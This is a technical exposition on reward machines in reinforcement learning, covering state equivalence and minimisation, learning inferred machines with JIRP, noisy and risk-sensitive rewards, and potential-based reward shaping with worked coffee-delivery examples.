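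The language may not determine the rewards even when a fixed rule derives them from the accepting states. Xu and colleagues describe a class of machines that output 1 whenever they enter a final state from a different state, and 0 otherwise. The base machine belongs to this class. If we add a second final state, reached from u2 on o, the accepted traces are the same, since every trace that reaches u2 is still a success, but the machine also rewards a second office visit. On c o o, it outputs 0, 1, 1 instead of 0, 1, 0. Minimising the automaton before adding rewards would merge the two final states and lose the second reward, while adding the rewards first preserves it.

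### When merging the two is unsafe

Merging "done" and "failed" is safe if only the rewards depend on the machine state, but often something else does too. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that reward machines correspond to the standard machines of automata theory except for their terminal states, which end the episode (one attempt at the task, after which the environment resets). Standard minimisation ignores this exception.

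Suppose a delivery ends the episode but a failure doesn't, so after breaking a decoration the agent continues until it reaches a limit of 100 steps. It can take a careful route that always succeeds in 12 steps, or a quick route that takes 4 steps and breaks a decoration half the time. If the goal is to maximize reward per step over many episodes, the careful route earns 1/12, or about 0.083. The quick route averages a reward of 0.5 and a length of 52 steps per episode, so it earns less than 0.01 per step.

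A merged state has to treat both outcomes alike. If that state ends the episode, the quick route takes 4 steps whether or not it succeeds and earns 0.125 per step, so the agent prefers the route that breaks decorations.

The merger is harmful when the objective is reward per step, but not when it is the discounted return of a single episode. With γ = 0.9, that return is about 0.31 for the careful route and 0.36 for the quick one, whether or not a failure ends the episode.

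The remedy is to treat the end of an episode as part of the output. Two states then start in the same block only if they give the same rewards and either both end the episode or both don't. The same applies to anything else that someone reads off the machine, such as a success report. Minimising a machine before extending it is also risky. If a designer later adds a second errand available only after a successful delivery, "done" and "failed" no longer lead to the same rewards, but the smaller machine has already merged them.

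### Equivalent states have equal values

An agent that maximises expected return doesn't need separate values for equivalent machine states. A Q-function gives the expected return of taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards. The product has one Q-function, Qᵛ(s, a), for each machine state v. Xu and colleagues prove that if v and w are equivalent machine states, possibly from different machines, then Qᵛ(s, a) = Qʷ(s, a) for every environment state s and action a.

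The proof first shows that equivalent states have equivalent successors. For any label ℓ and any continuation z, reading ℓ followed by z earns the same reward sequence from v as from w. Removing the first reward from both sequences leaves the rewards for z, which are still equal. The states that ℓ leads to from v and from w are therefore equivalent.

Next, suppose that the agent has only k steps left, and let Qₖᵛ(s, a) be its best expected return. With no steps left this is 0. Otherwise

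Qₖᵛ(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ρ(v, ℓ) + γ · max Qₖ₋₁ᵛ′(s′, a′)].

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, ℓ is the label L(s, a, s′), v′ is the machine state δ(v, ℓ), and the maximum is over the next action a′. Replacing v by w leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The reward for ℓ is the same because v and w are equivalent, and the maximum is the same because their successors are equivalent and the result already holds for k − 1 steps. The two functions therefore agree for every k. As k grows, discounting makes the rewards beyond the horizon negligible, so the full Q-functions agree as well.

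If two machines are reward-equivalent, their start states are equivalent, and so are the states they reach after any trace. The same actions are then optimal after every history, so the machines are policy-equivalent in every environment. But policy-equivalent machines need not be reward-equivalent. For example, giving a reward of 2 instead of 1 for the delivery doubles every return without changing how the policies rank. Some machines also give parts of a reward at different times without changing which policies are optimal.

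Xu and colleagues use the theorem to reuse Q-functions while their algorithm is still inferring the reward machine. Each time the algorithm replaces its hypothesis, it compares every state of the new machine with every state of the old one and copies the Q-function wherever two states are equivalent. Without this step, it would have to discard all the Q-functions it has learned.

For example, suppose an early hypothesis has two states and gives a reward of 1 for the first office visit, with or without coffee. In the three-cell corridor, the agent walks right from the hall expecting 1 and receives 0. With further data, the algorithm infers the base machine. The old start state behaves like u1, "coffee in hand", since both give 1 at the next o and 0 until then. The agent can therefore reuse its old values for the hall, 1 for going right and 0.81 for going left, once it has coffee. Only u0,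 the state without coffee, has no counterpart in the old machine.

The old and new start states themselves can never match, because the new machine fits a trace that the old one got wrong.

Xu and colleagues state the theorem for two machines that both encode the true rewards, but a hypothesis that the algorithm has just rejected doesn't encode them. Copying is still justified, because the proof uses only the equivalence of the two states. The copied values may still be inexact, because the agent updates the current machine state's values with the rewards it actually receives, including the ones that contradict the hypothesis. Further learning can correct such errors, and the algorithm's convergence guarantee also covers the version with copying.

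The amount of time saved by copying is less clear. In an office grid, the full algorithm found an optimal policy within 150,000 training steps, while two methods without an inferred machine had reached only 60% of the optimal reward after 200,000 steps. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of copying from that of the rest of the algorithm.

### Noisy rewards

So far, each transition has had a fixed reward. In a stochastic reward machine, which Corazza and colleagues introduced for cases like fluctuating ore prices, each transition has a probability distribution over rewards instead. The transitions between machine states are still deterministic. Two such machines are equivalent in expectation if their expected rewards agree at every step of every label sequence.

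Such machines have the same optimal policies. Replacing every reward distribution in both machines with its mean leaves every Q-function unchanged, because a Q-function depends on the next reward only through its expected value. The two new machines output fixed rewards and are reward-equivalent, so the theorem above applies to them. To minimise a stochastic machine for an agent that maximises expected return, one can therefore group states by their mean rewards and ignore the noise.

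A learner does not know the mean rewards in advance, and noise is a serious problem for an algorithm that expects exact rewards. If the same label sequence earns 0.95 in one trace and 1 in another, no machine with fixed rewards fits both. A machine that fits may exist if no sequence repeats, but it needs extra states just to reproduce the noise.

Corazza and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the learner knows a bound ε on the noise. A reward contradicts the hypothesis only if it lies more than ε from the predicted mean. When that happens, the algorithm first tries to adjust the means without changing the states or transitions. If no adjustment fits the stored traces, it looks for a new structure with as few states as possible.

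This requires that noise on one transition doesn't hide the rewards of another. Suppose one transition gives rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and another from 0.1 to 0.2. With ε = 0.5, a predicted mean of 0.5 fits every reward from both, so the algorithm could treat them as one although their means are 0.5 and 0.15. If the second range were 0.1 to 0.9, treating them as one would be harmless, because both means would be 0.5.

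They tested the method in two environments, with ten runs for each algorithm. In Mining, the agent has to find equipment, collect gold or platinum and take it to a market while avoiding traps. They compared their method with Xu and colleagues' algorithm and with a simple fix for that algorithm, which replays every contradictory trace 20 times and averages the rewards. Their method reached an optimal policy fastest. The original algorithm kept inferring larger machines until it ran out of time.

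The other environment, Harvest, is harder for the averaging method. The agent plants, waters, harvests and sells a crop, and the mean reward depends on whether the field is in a good, medium or bad state at harvest time. Every transition of the environment has its own label, so the agent rarely sees the same label sequence twice. The averaging method needed only five samples per trace but got stuck trying to collect them. The original algorithm timed out again, while the new method learned the optimal policy. Without noise, all three methods did about equally well in both environments, so tolerating noise seems to reduce performance little when rewards are noise-free.

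The result about expectations depends on deterministic transitions. In *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Dohmen, Topper and colleagues (2021) make the transitions random instead of the rewards. In their version of the office task, the coffee machine produces weak coffee 10% of the time, and the office rejects it on delivery. Their reward machine has separate states for good and weak coffee. In this example, a stochastic reward machine could do just as well with a single state for both and give a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 on delivery, because each cup is delivered only once.

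Now suppose the agent carries a flask and can serve from it many times. If all the servings in a flask are good or all are weak, one rejection means that the rest will fail too, so going back for a refill may be worthwhile. If the quality of each serving is independent, a rejection doesn't help predict the next result. The expected reward for each serving, given only the labels, is 0.9 in both cases, but the best behaviour after a rejection can differ.

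### Agents that care about risk

Equal mean rewards are also not enough to make two machines equivalent for a risk-averse agent. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) studies when an agent can plan in a simplified model of its environment and still act optimally in the real one. Its main example amounts to comparing two one-state reward machines. The agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, a and b. In both machines, a always gives a reward of 0. The reward for b is 1 or −1 with equal probability in one machine and always 0 in the other.

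The machines are equivalent in expectation, and every policy has an expected return of 0 under both. With γ = ½, though, always choosing b in the noisy machine gives a return uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, with variance 4/3. An agent that maximises the mean minus λ times the variance, for some λ > 0, therefore values always choosing b at −4λ/3 and always choosing a at 0. In the noise-free machine it is indifferent between the two, so if it planned with that machine, it might choose b every time.

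Another common measure of risk is the average over the worst outcomes. The worst 10% of returns from b average −1.8 in the noisy machine and 0 in the other.

Kastner and colleagues prove that a model with the correct expected returns guarantees an optimal choice only for measures of returns that are increasing functions of the mean. They also prove that a model is good enough for any measure of risk if every policy has the same distribution of returns in the model as in the real environment. Two stochastic reward machines meet this condition if they have the same reward distribution, not just the same mean, at every step of every label sequence. The first step of minimising a machine for a risk-averse agent can therefore safely group states by their full reward distributions. Grouping them by their means can merge a state that gives a random reward with one that gives a fixed reward.

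## Machines that pay the same rewards on the traces an environment allows

Reward equivalence compares two machines on every trace, including traces that no agent could produce. This is stricter than necessary for a machine used in only one building.

Suppose the three-cell corridor now has the hall at one end, the coffee station in the middle and the office at the other end. The agent starts in the hall and picks up coffee whenever it enters the station, so it can't reach the office without coffee. A reward machine for this corridor doesn't need to check for coffee, so two states are enough.

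| Machine state | c | o | d | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0, not delivered | v0, 0 | **v1, 1** | v0, 0 | v0, 0 |
| v1, delivered | v1, 0 | v1, 0 | v1, 0 | v1, 0 |

This coffee-blind machine gives 1 for the first o, while the base machine gives 1 for the first o that comes after a c. Their rewards differ on the trace o. But in this corridor every o has a c somewhere before it, so the agent receives the same rewards from both.

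Xu and colleagues call a run attainable if each of its steps has a positive probability, and a trace attainable if some attainable run produces it. Which traces are attainable depends on the start state, the possible transitions and the labels, but not on the agent's policy or how likely each possible transition is. If two machines output the same rewards on all attainable traces, every policy has the same expected return under both in that environment, so the same policies are optimal.

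Reward-equivalent machines meet this condition in every environment. Conversely, machines that meet it in every environment are reward-equivalent, because some environments allow any label at any step. But two machines that agree in one environment may disagree in another. For example, opening a side door between the hall and the office makes the trace o attainable. The best plan is still to go through the station, for a return of 0.9. An agent that plans with the coffee-blind machine instead walks straight through the door, expecting a return of 1, and receives 0.

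### What JIRP guarantees

A learner that sees only labels and rewards can at best match the true reward machine on attainable traces. Xu and colleagues prove that their inference algorithm, JIRP, achieves this if the episodes are long enough. Suppose the environment has |M| states, the true reward machine has |A| states, and every episode lasts at least 2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1 steps. Then, with probability 1, JIRP eventually settles on a machine that is reward-equivalent to the true one on attainable traces (their Lemma 2), and JIRP's policy converges to an optimal one (Theorem 1).

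The proof combines exploration with a limit on how often the hypothesis can change. The agent sometimes picks a random action during learning, so every attainable run that fits into an episode eventually occurs. Each hypothesis is a smallest machine that fits the stored traces. The true machine also fits them, so the hypothesis never has more than |A| states. A rejected hypothesis is never chosen again, because it does not fit some stored trace. There are only finitely many machines with at most |A| states for a given set of labels and rewards, so the hypothesis eventually stops changing.

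If the final hypothesis gave different rewards from the true machine on some attainable trace, it would also do so on one short enough to fit into an episode. That trace would eventually occur and force another change to the hypothesis, so the hypothesis would not be final.

If the side door opens in only one episode in a million, the trace o is still attainable, but the agent will need at least a million episodes on average to find out that the coffee-blind machine is wrong.

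JIRP can also satisfy the guarantee without learning the machine the designer had in mind. Without the side door, the coffee-blind machine fits every trace the agent can produce, so JIRP's hypothesis never has more than two states and can't become the three-state base machine.

### How long the episodes must be

The required episode length grows very quickly with the size of the environment. For the corridor and the base machine, |M| and |A| are both 3, so the required length is 2⁴ · 4 − 1 = 63 steps. The same machine would require about 2.6 × 10³³ steps on the office grid in Xu and colleagues' experiments, which has 9 × 12 = 108 cells.

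The exponential comes from the step in the proof that makes a nondeterministic automaton deterministic. Xu and colleagues build this automaton from the environment so that it accepts exactly the attainable traces. It is nondeterministic because the same label can lead to different environment states, and the deterministic version can need up to 2^|M| states. They then apply the standard bound on the shortest trace that separates two deterministic automata.

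We can avoid this step by running the environment, the true machine and the hypothesis side by side and tracking the triple of states they are in. As in the test for two automata, a shortest run to a disagreement never repeats a triple, because cutting out the part between two occurrences would leave a shorter one. That shorter run would still be attainable, since what can happen next in the environment depends only on its current state. The hypothesis has at most |A| states, so there are at most |M| · |A|² triples, and episodes of that length are long enough. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

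The table compares the two bounds for tasks that need three machine states, counting one environment state per cell.

| Environment and task | Cells | Xu and colleagues' bound | Parallel-run bound | Episode length they used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: coffee, then office | 3 | 63 | 27 | none |
| Office grid: coffee, then office | 108 | 2.6 × 10³³ | 972 | 1,000 |
| Minecraft-style grid: wood, then workbench | 441 | 4.5 × 10¹³³ | 3,969 | 400 |

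The episodes in the office grid were long enough for this task by the smaller bound, which rises to 2,700 for two other tasks there because they need five machine states. In the Minecraft-style grid, the episodes were too short by either bound. JIRP still found optimal policies there within 400,000 training steps, while two methods without an inferred machine reached only half the optimal reward after 600,000. Both bounds cover the worst possible environment, and in an ordinary grid the agent can usually detect a wrong hypothesis within a few steps.

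### A learned machine that differs from the true one

In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, a car has to drive through a residential area from A to B. It must not stop at intersections when it is on a priority road, but on an ordinary road it must stop at each one for exactly one time step. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches B without breaking these rules.

With episodes of 100 steps, JIRP converged to optimal policies within 100,000 training steps, while the two comparison methods still received almost no reward after two million. The reward machine JIRP inferred by the end of a typical run differed from the true one, but Xu and colleagues report that the two machines are equivalent on all attainable traces.

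Such differences are possible because some labels can't occur in some situations. For example, a car that stops stays on the same road, so no trace contains a stop that takes it from a priority road to an ordinary one. A reward machine still needs an entry for that label.

In the experiments, Xu and colleagues used a fast inference method that arranges the stored traces in a tree and merges states as long as the result still fits the data. It fills the gaps by sending every transition without data to a sink state, where the reward is fixed but arbitrary. These rewards don't reflect the task, and they could matter if a new road allowed traces that use these transitions.

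The fast method doesn't always find a machine with the fewest states, so the convergence guarantee doesn't apply to it. The agreement on attainable traces found in the driving task therefore doesn't follow from Lemma 2.

### More than one smallest machine

The minimal machine is unique under reward equivalence, but not when only attainable traces count. Here is another two-state machine for the corridor without the side door.

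| Machine state | c | o | d | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 (start) | w1, 0 | w1, 0 | w0, 0 | w1, 0 |
| w1 | w0, 0 | **w1, 1** | w1, 0 | w0, 0 |

On the trace c n c o, the machine passes through w0, w1, w0, w1, w1 and outputs 0, 0, 0, 1, as it should. If the agent then goes back to the station and enters the office again, the machine is in w0 at the station and outputs 0 for the second visit. This works because the agent is at the station after every odd number of steps and at one end of the corridor after every even number. Whenever the agent is at the station, the machine is in w1 before the delivery and in w0 after it.

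A machine with one state would not work, because it would give the same reward for every o. The coffee-blind machine and this alternating one are therefore both as small as possible. They are not isomorphic, because the first changes state only once and the second changes state at almost every step.

They also give wrong rewards on different traces if someone opens the side door. On the trace o, the coffee-blind machine wrongly gives 1, while the alternating machine correctly gives 0. On c n o, where the agent fetches coffee, returns to the hall and takes the door, the coffee-blind machine correctly gives 1, while the alternating machine wrongly gives 0.

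Circuit designers call an input that can't occur a "don't care", because they can choose any response to it. Kim and Newborn (1972), in *The Simplification of Sequential Machines with Input Restrictions*, studied how to simplify a machine whose input comes from another machine that cannot generate certain sequences. Larrauri and Bloem (2021), in *Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy Machines*, call the machine that produces the sequences the head and the one that reads them the tail. A smaller tail can replace the original exactly when both give the same outputs on every sequence the head can produce. If the head is the environment and the tail is the reward machine, this condition is reward equivalence on attainable traces.

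To find the smallest tail, Larrauri and Bloem compare states of the product, each of which is a pair of a head state and a tail state. Two pairs are compatible if they give the same rewards on every continuation possible from both. Unlike equivalence, compatibility isn't transitive.

In the corridor, (hall, u0) is compatible with both (station, u1) and (station, u2) because it shares no continuation with either. The next label must be c from the hall and n or o from the station. But the two station pairs are incompatible with each other, since o gives a reward of 1 from one and 0 from the other. A machine can therefore use one state for (hall, u0) and either station pair, but not for all three. The coffee-blind machine groups (hall, u0) with (station, u1), and the alternating machine groups it with (station, u2).

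Larrauri and Bloem prove that a smallest machine corresponds to a smallest collection of groups that meets three conditions. The groups may overlap, but all pairs within a group must be compatible, at least one group must contain the start pair, and for each group and label, all the successors of the group's pairs under that label must be in a single group.

### Why the smallest machine is hard to find

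Partition refinement no longer works because it relies on transitivity. Choosing the groups is more like colouring a graph with as few colours as possible so that neighbouring points have different colours. Each colour is a machine state, and incompatible pairs are neighbours. Deciding whether a given number of colours is enough is NP-complete. *On Minimization and Learning of Deterministic ω-Automata* (2022) uses this problem to prove that minimising certain automata for infinite traces is NP-hard when some traces are don't cares.

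*On nondeterminism in combinatorial filters* (2021) draws the same contrast for filters, finite-state devices that turn a stream of observations into outputs. Myhill–Nerode classes make it easy to minimise a deterministic automaton, but minimising a filter is NP-complete because it requires covering all the states with the fewest possible sets of mutually compatible states.

Pfleeger (1973), in *State Reduction in Incompletely Specified Finite-State Machines*, had already shown that deciding whether a machine with missing table entries can be reduced to k states is "polynomial complete", an early name for NP-complete. Larrauri and Bloem extend the hardness to heads and tails. Given a machine with missing entries, they construct a head that produces exactly the sequences for which the entries exist, followed by a filler symbol repeated forever. The tail is the same machine with its gaps filled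 in arbitrarily. This tail can be replaced by a machine with k states exactly when k states are enough for the original machine.

The construction also applies to reward machines if the head's inputs are the actions in a deterministic environment and the tail's outputs are rewards. Finding the smallest reward machine that gives the same rewards as the true machine on the attainable traces is therefore NP-hard, even with complete knowledge of the environment and the true machine.

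Checking a proposed machine is much easier, because running the environment and the two machines in parallel visits only a limited number of state triples.

Kim and Newborn's method for the harder problem first makes the head deterministic, the same step that makes the JIRP bound exponential. With |H| head states and |T| tail states, this can produce a machine of size 2^|H| · |T|, which must still go through the hard part of the minimisation. Larrauri and Bloem skip this step and use a machine of size proportional to |H| · |T|. They find a set of mutually incompatible states, whose size is a lower bound on the number of groups, and then use a general-purpose logic solver to test increasing numbers of groups. In the corridor, (station, u1) and (station, u2) are incompatible, so at least two states are necessary.

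They tested the method on random heads and tails of equal size. It solved every instance in under a minute, while a more direct use of the solver completed none with 12 or more states per machine within ten minutes. In about half the cases, the lower bound alone was enough to prove that the tail was already as small as possible. Random machines may be easier than the ones engineers care about, so these results don't establish how well the method works in practice. But related searches are in current use. *SemML 2.0* (2026) describes a tool that generates controllers from logical specifications and adapts a method that also searches for overlapping groups of states.

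*Minimum-State Sequential Circuits for a Restricted Class of Incompletely Specified Flow Tables* (1962) describes more efficient procedures for the special case of certain relay circuits whose flow tables have unspecified entries only because of limits on how the inputs can change.

JIRP faces a similar problem every time it infers a hypothesis, because any trace outside its finite sample is a don't care. Xu and colleagues note that deciding whether any machine with k states fits a sample is NP-complete. Their exact method uses a logic solver to check whether a one-state machine fits, then a two-state machine, and so on until one does. This doesn't scale to large problems, so they used a faster method in the experiments.

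### Minimising the product instead

Planning researchers dealt with impossible traces long before the term "reward machine" existed, but they minimised the whole decision process rather than a separate reward machine. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, describe their earlier algorithm, which converts rewards written in a temporal logic into an ordinary MDP with as few states as possible. Each state of this MDP combines an environment state with the relevant history, so it corresponds to a state of the product of environment and reward machine.

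Minimising the product restores uniqueness. Product states that share an environment state have the same possible continuations, so "same rewards on every possible continuation" is a transitive relation among them. In the corridor, the product with the base machine has six reachable pairs. Because the agent must go through the station either way, (hall, u0) and (hall, u1) can merge, which leaves five. The products with the coffee-blind machine and the alternating machine also have five states each, and they are identical except for the names of their states.

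Thiébaux and colleagues distinguish two standards for merging product states. True minimality merges two states if they share an environment state and give the same rewards on every feasible continuation. Blind minimality requires the same rewards on every continuation, feasible or not. In the corridor, the truly minimal process has five states and the blind-minimal one has six, because the base machine's states u0 and u1 give different rewards on the continuation o.

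Thiébaux and colleagues prefer blind minimality, even though the truly minimal process can be exponentially smaller. Their planners search forward from the start state, build only the part of the process they need, and return the best policy found when time runs out. To build the truly minimal process, a planner would have to determine which continuations are impossible, which may require looking far ahead. Suppose a request at one step earns a reward if a goal is true exactly k steps later. If the goal can never be true at that moment, the planner doesn't need to keep track of the request, but it can establish this only by exploring k steps ahead. Doing that for the whole process before planning would defeat the purpose of a planner that can stop at any time.

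In the experiments, the benefits of the blind approach usually outweighed the burden of its extra states. It did worse when the goal was unreachable, because it tracked requests that could never be rewarded. When the request was unreachable, it tracked nothing, while the methods based on Bacchus and colleagues' work either needed computationally heavy preprocessing to detect this or missed it.

The method designed to produce a truly minimal process didn't always do so. In an example with n conditions, each earning the same reward if it had held at the previous step, the blind method produced a process at most three times the size of the original. The method designed for minimality produced one larger than the original by a factor proportional to n, because the process recorded which conditions had held when only their number affected the reward.

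Even a minimal process can contain distinctions that an optimal agent never uses, because the process must give the right rewards under every policy. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. If bad weather makes the delivery too risky to attempt, the time of the order does not affect the best policy. Their 1997 method adds the history without trying to minimise it and lets the planning algorithm ignore what turns out to be irrelevant.

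Blind merging is also useful if the building may change, because it keeps (hall, u0) and (hall, u1) apart even though the difference has no effect in the closed corridor. Once the side door opens, an agent in the hall needs to know whether it already has coffee, and the blind-minimal process still records this.

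## Different rewards, same optimal policies in every environment

Two reward machines can give different rewards on almost every trace and still have the same optimal policies in every environment. Here, a policy may depend on the whole history, and the task never ends unless stated otherwise.

### Scaling and potential shaping

The simplest way to change the rewards without changing the optimal policies is to multiply all rewards by the same positive number α. This multiplies every policy's expected return by α, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

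Potential shaping, a less obvious case, assigns a number Φ(u), called the potential, to each machine state u and adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward for each transition from u to u′. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced it for decision processes, with potentials on the process's states. It carries over to reward machines because the machine state is part of the product's state.

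To see why it is safe, suppose the machine passes through the states x₀, x₁, …, x_T. The added rewards contribute

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] + …

to the return. The term γΦ(x₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(x₁) from the second, the next pair cancels in the same way, and so on. Only the two ends of the sum remain:

γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀).

As T grows, γᵀ approaches 0, and Φ(x_T) stays bounded because the machine has finitely many states. The discounted sum of the added rewards is therefore −Φ(x₀). The machine always starts in the same state, so this sum is the same on every run, whatever the agent does.

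Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) states that shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by that state's potential, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

Because shaping shifts the return by the same amount on every run, not just on average, it also doesn't change which policies are optimal for an agent that maximises the mean return minus λ times the variance. Scaling the rewards can change which policies are optimal for this agent. Doubling them doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the agent may switch to a safer policy.

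### The coffee machine with an early reward

Suppose a designer wants the agent to receive something for picking up coffee. In the base machine, we can set Φ(u1) = 0.5 and leave the other two potentials at 0. With γ = 0.9, the rewards become:

| Machine state | c | o | d | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0, no coffee | u1, **0.45** | u0, 0 | u0, 0 | u0, 0 |
| u1, coffee in hand | u1, −0.05 | u2, **0.5** | u1, −0.05 | u1, −0.05 |
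| u2, done | u2, 0 | u2, 0 | u2, 0 | u2, 0 |

Picking up coffee adds γ · 0.5 = 0.45. Each step holding it adds 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, and the reward for delivery is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The shaped machine returns 0.45 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.9 on the trace c o and 0.45 − 0.9 · 0.05 + 0.81 · 0.5 = 0.81 on c n o. Both returns equal the base machine's, with no constant shift, because the start state has potential 0.

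Without the small penalty for waiting, adding 0.45 for the first pickup can change the optimal policy. Suppose that in some building the agent must choose between a nearby coffee station from which it can never reach the office and a distant one where it gets coffee at step 12 and delivers it at step 13. The nearby coffee is worth 0.45, while delivering the distant coffee is worth only about 0.42, including the bonus, so the agent takes the coffee it can't deliver. In the shaped machine, the penalties for holding coffee forever total 0.05 · (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.45, which exactly cancels the early reward.

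A bonus for every pickup before the delivery is worse. In the corridor with the hall in the middle, an agent that shuttles between hall and station forever earns about 2.37, while delivering straight away earns 1.26. This kind of mistake has happened in practice. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

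Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials automatically. They treat the reward machine as a small decision process in which the agent chooses the labels, find the best possible return v(u) from each machine state u, and set Φ(u) = −v(u). In their reward machine for coffee delivery, the episode ends when the agent delivers the coffee or breaks a decoration. The potentials are −0.9 without coffee, −1 with coffee and 0 at the end.

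Every return is exactly 0.9 higher than in the original machine, although the resulting rewards look wrong at first. Waiting without coffee gives a reward of 0.09 per step, and breaking a decoration gives 0.9 or 1. An agent that breaks a decoration immediately gets 0.9 in total, one that waits forever also gets 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, and one that produces c o gets 1.8. The designer can't avoid rewarding breakage by giving it a lower potential than success because, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note, all terminal states must have the same potential.

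### When an episode stops early

This restriction comes from the term γᵀΦ(x_T), which vanishes only if the run continues forever. If an episode stops after the label c, the shaped coffee machine has given a reward of 0.45 and the base machine 0. If it stops after c n, the difference in return is 0.405. In general, if an episode stops after T steps while the agent is holding coffee, the shaped machine's return is 0.5γᵀ higher, and no later step cancels the difference.

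This can change the optimal policy. Suppose every episode stops after ten steps. A nearby coffee machine works 40% of the time, and when it does, the agent has just enough time to deliver the coffee at step 10. A distant one always works but leaves no time for delivery. Under the base reward machine, choosing the nearby coffee machine is worth 0.4 · 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.155 and choosing the distant one is worth 0. Under the shaped reward machine, the nearby one is still worth 0.155, but the distant one is worth 0.5 · 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.174, so the agent chooses the distant one and never delivers coffee.

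Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two terminal states. Entering the first gives a reward of 100 and entering the second gives 0, but the first has a potential of 10 and the second a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent wrongly chooses the second state whenever γ is greater than 10/99. Grześ points out that an earlier proposal, to add no shaping reward on the final transition, only moves the problem to the states just before the end.

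Grześ solves this by setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops. In the coffee machine, a final step spent holding coffee then gives a reward of −0.5 instead of −0.05, and a pickup on the final step gives a reward of 0. If a time limit ends the episode, the reward machine can apply this correction only if a label marks that the limit has been reached. Otherwise the training program has to apply it.

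Even adding the same constant to every reward can change the optimal policy when episodes can end. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to each reward is potential shaping with Φ = −10 everywhere, and it raises all returns by 10. With the same change in a task where a delivery ends the episode, the agent earns 2.8 by delivering at the second step and 10 by never delivering.

Another problem is that cancelling early rewards only at the end of an episode can require very large penalties. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, keep exploration bonuses from changing the optimal policy by subtracting them all, adjusted for discounting, on the last step. If γ = 0.9, cancelling a bonus from the first step of a 100-step episode takes a penalty about 34,000 times as large on the last step. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving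 Reward Shaping*, found that an agent trained this way never scored in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with long episodes, which they attribute to the large final penalties. The shaped coffee machine avoids such penalties because the agent loses a little reward at every step, so the amount left to subtract never exceeds 0.5.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the proof needs extra conditions for a similar reason. According to Klassen, every policy must eventually reach a final state that it cannot leave and where it receives no further rewards, and the potential there must be 0.

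### Why no other added reward is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse for fixed states, actions (at least two) and discount factor. If adding a reward F(s, a, s′) leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every possible set of transition probabilities and every original reward function, then F is potential shaping.

These conditions are demanding. The theorem allows for transitions between any two states, but a reward machine rules many of them out. The coffee machine, for instance, can never go from u2 back to u0. This restriction might leave room for other safe rewards.

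*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves that the converse still holds when there are restrictions on which transitions are possible. The proof requires only that if a state has two possible successors, the agent could have different actions that lead to them. A designer who knows that the environment is a grid, but not where its walls are, is therefore still limited to potential shaping. The result also covers reward machines if we treat labels as actions, because different successors of a machine state always require different labels.

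The main idea of the proof is short. F must be safe for every original reward, including one that is 0 everywhere. Under that reward all policies are optimal, so all policies must also be optimal when F is the only reward. The return from F after a given machine state u is therefore the same whatever labels follow. Call this return −Φ(u). The first step contributes F(u, ℓ) and the rest contributes γ times the return from the next state u′, so

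−Φ(u) = F(u, ℓ) − γΦ(u′),

and rearranging gives F(u, ℓ) = γΦ(u′) − Φ(u).

Jenner and colleagues derive a quick check from this. When two routes of two steps each share a start and an end, a potential must add the same discounted total on both. For example, c n and n c both lead from u0 to u1. The shaped coffee machine adds 0.45 − 0.045 = 0.405 on the first and 0.9 · 0.45 = 0.405 on the second. The one-off bonus adds 0.45 and 0.405, so it isn't a potential. Passing this check on all such pairs of routes is enough to establish a potential if any two transitions out of the same state can meet again one step later, as they can in the coffee machine.

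Potentials can depend on more than the machine state. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, by Forbes and colleagues, reviews versions that also depend on the time step or the agent's action. If the potential depends on the action, the agent must add it back to its Q-values before choosing an action. The paper also reports that a 2015 method for turning any bonus into a potential of time, state and action was later shown to change optimal policies. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*, by Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022), uses potentials that combine progress in a task automaton with the agent's distance from the next subgoal. A machine that reads only labels can't generally output such rewards, since the same label can occur at different distances.

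Added rewards that don't come from a potential can also leave the optimal policies unchanged in a particular environment. Forbes and colleagues (2025) prove that such rewards exist in any non-trivial environment. Their method estimates how good each action is under the original rewards, and adjusts a bonus only when it would make a worse action look at least as good as a better one, or the reverse. This is consistent with the converse theorem because the adjustment depends on both the environment and the original rewards.

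### Shaping can change the number of states

Machines related by shaping can have minimal forms of different sizes. Suppose a machine has two states, p and q, from which every label leads to a third state s. Transitions from p give a reward of 0, and those from q give 0.2. Then p and q are not reward-equivalent, because their next rewards differ.

If Φ(q) = 0.2 and all other potentials are 0, leaving q gives a reward of 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, the same as leaving p, so the two states can merge. The reward for every transition into q from another state increases by 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.18. State q only recorded that the agent was due a reward, and the shaped machine gives that reward one step earlier at its discounted value.

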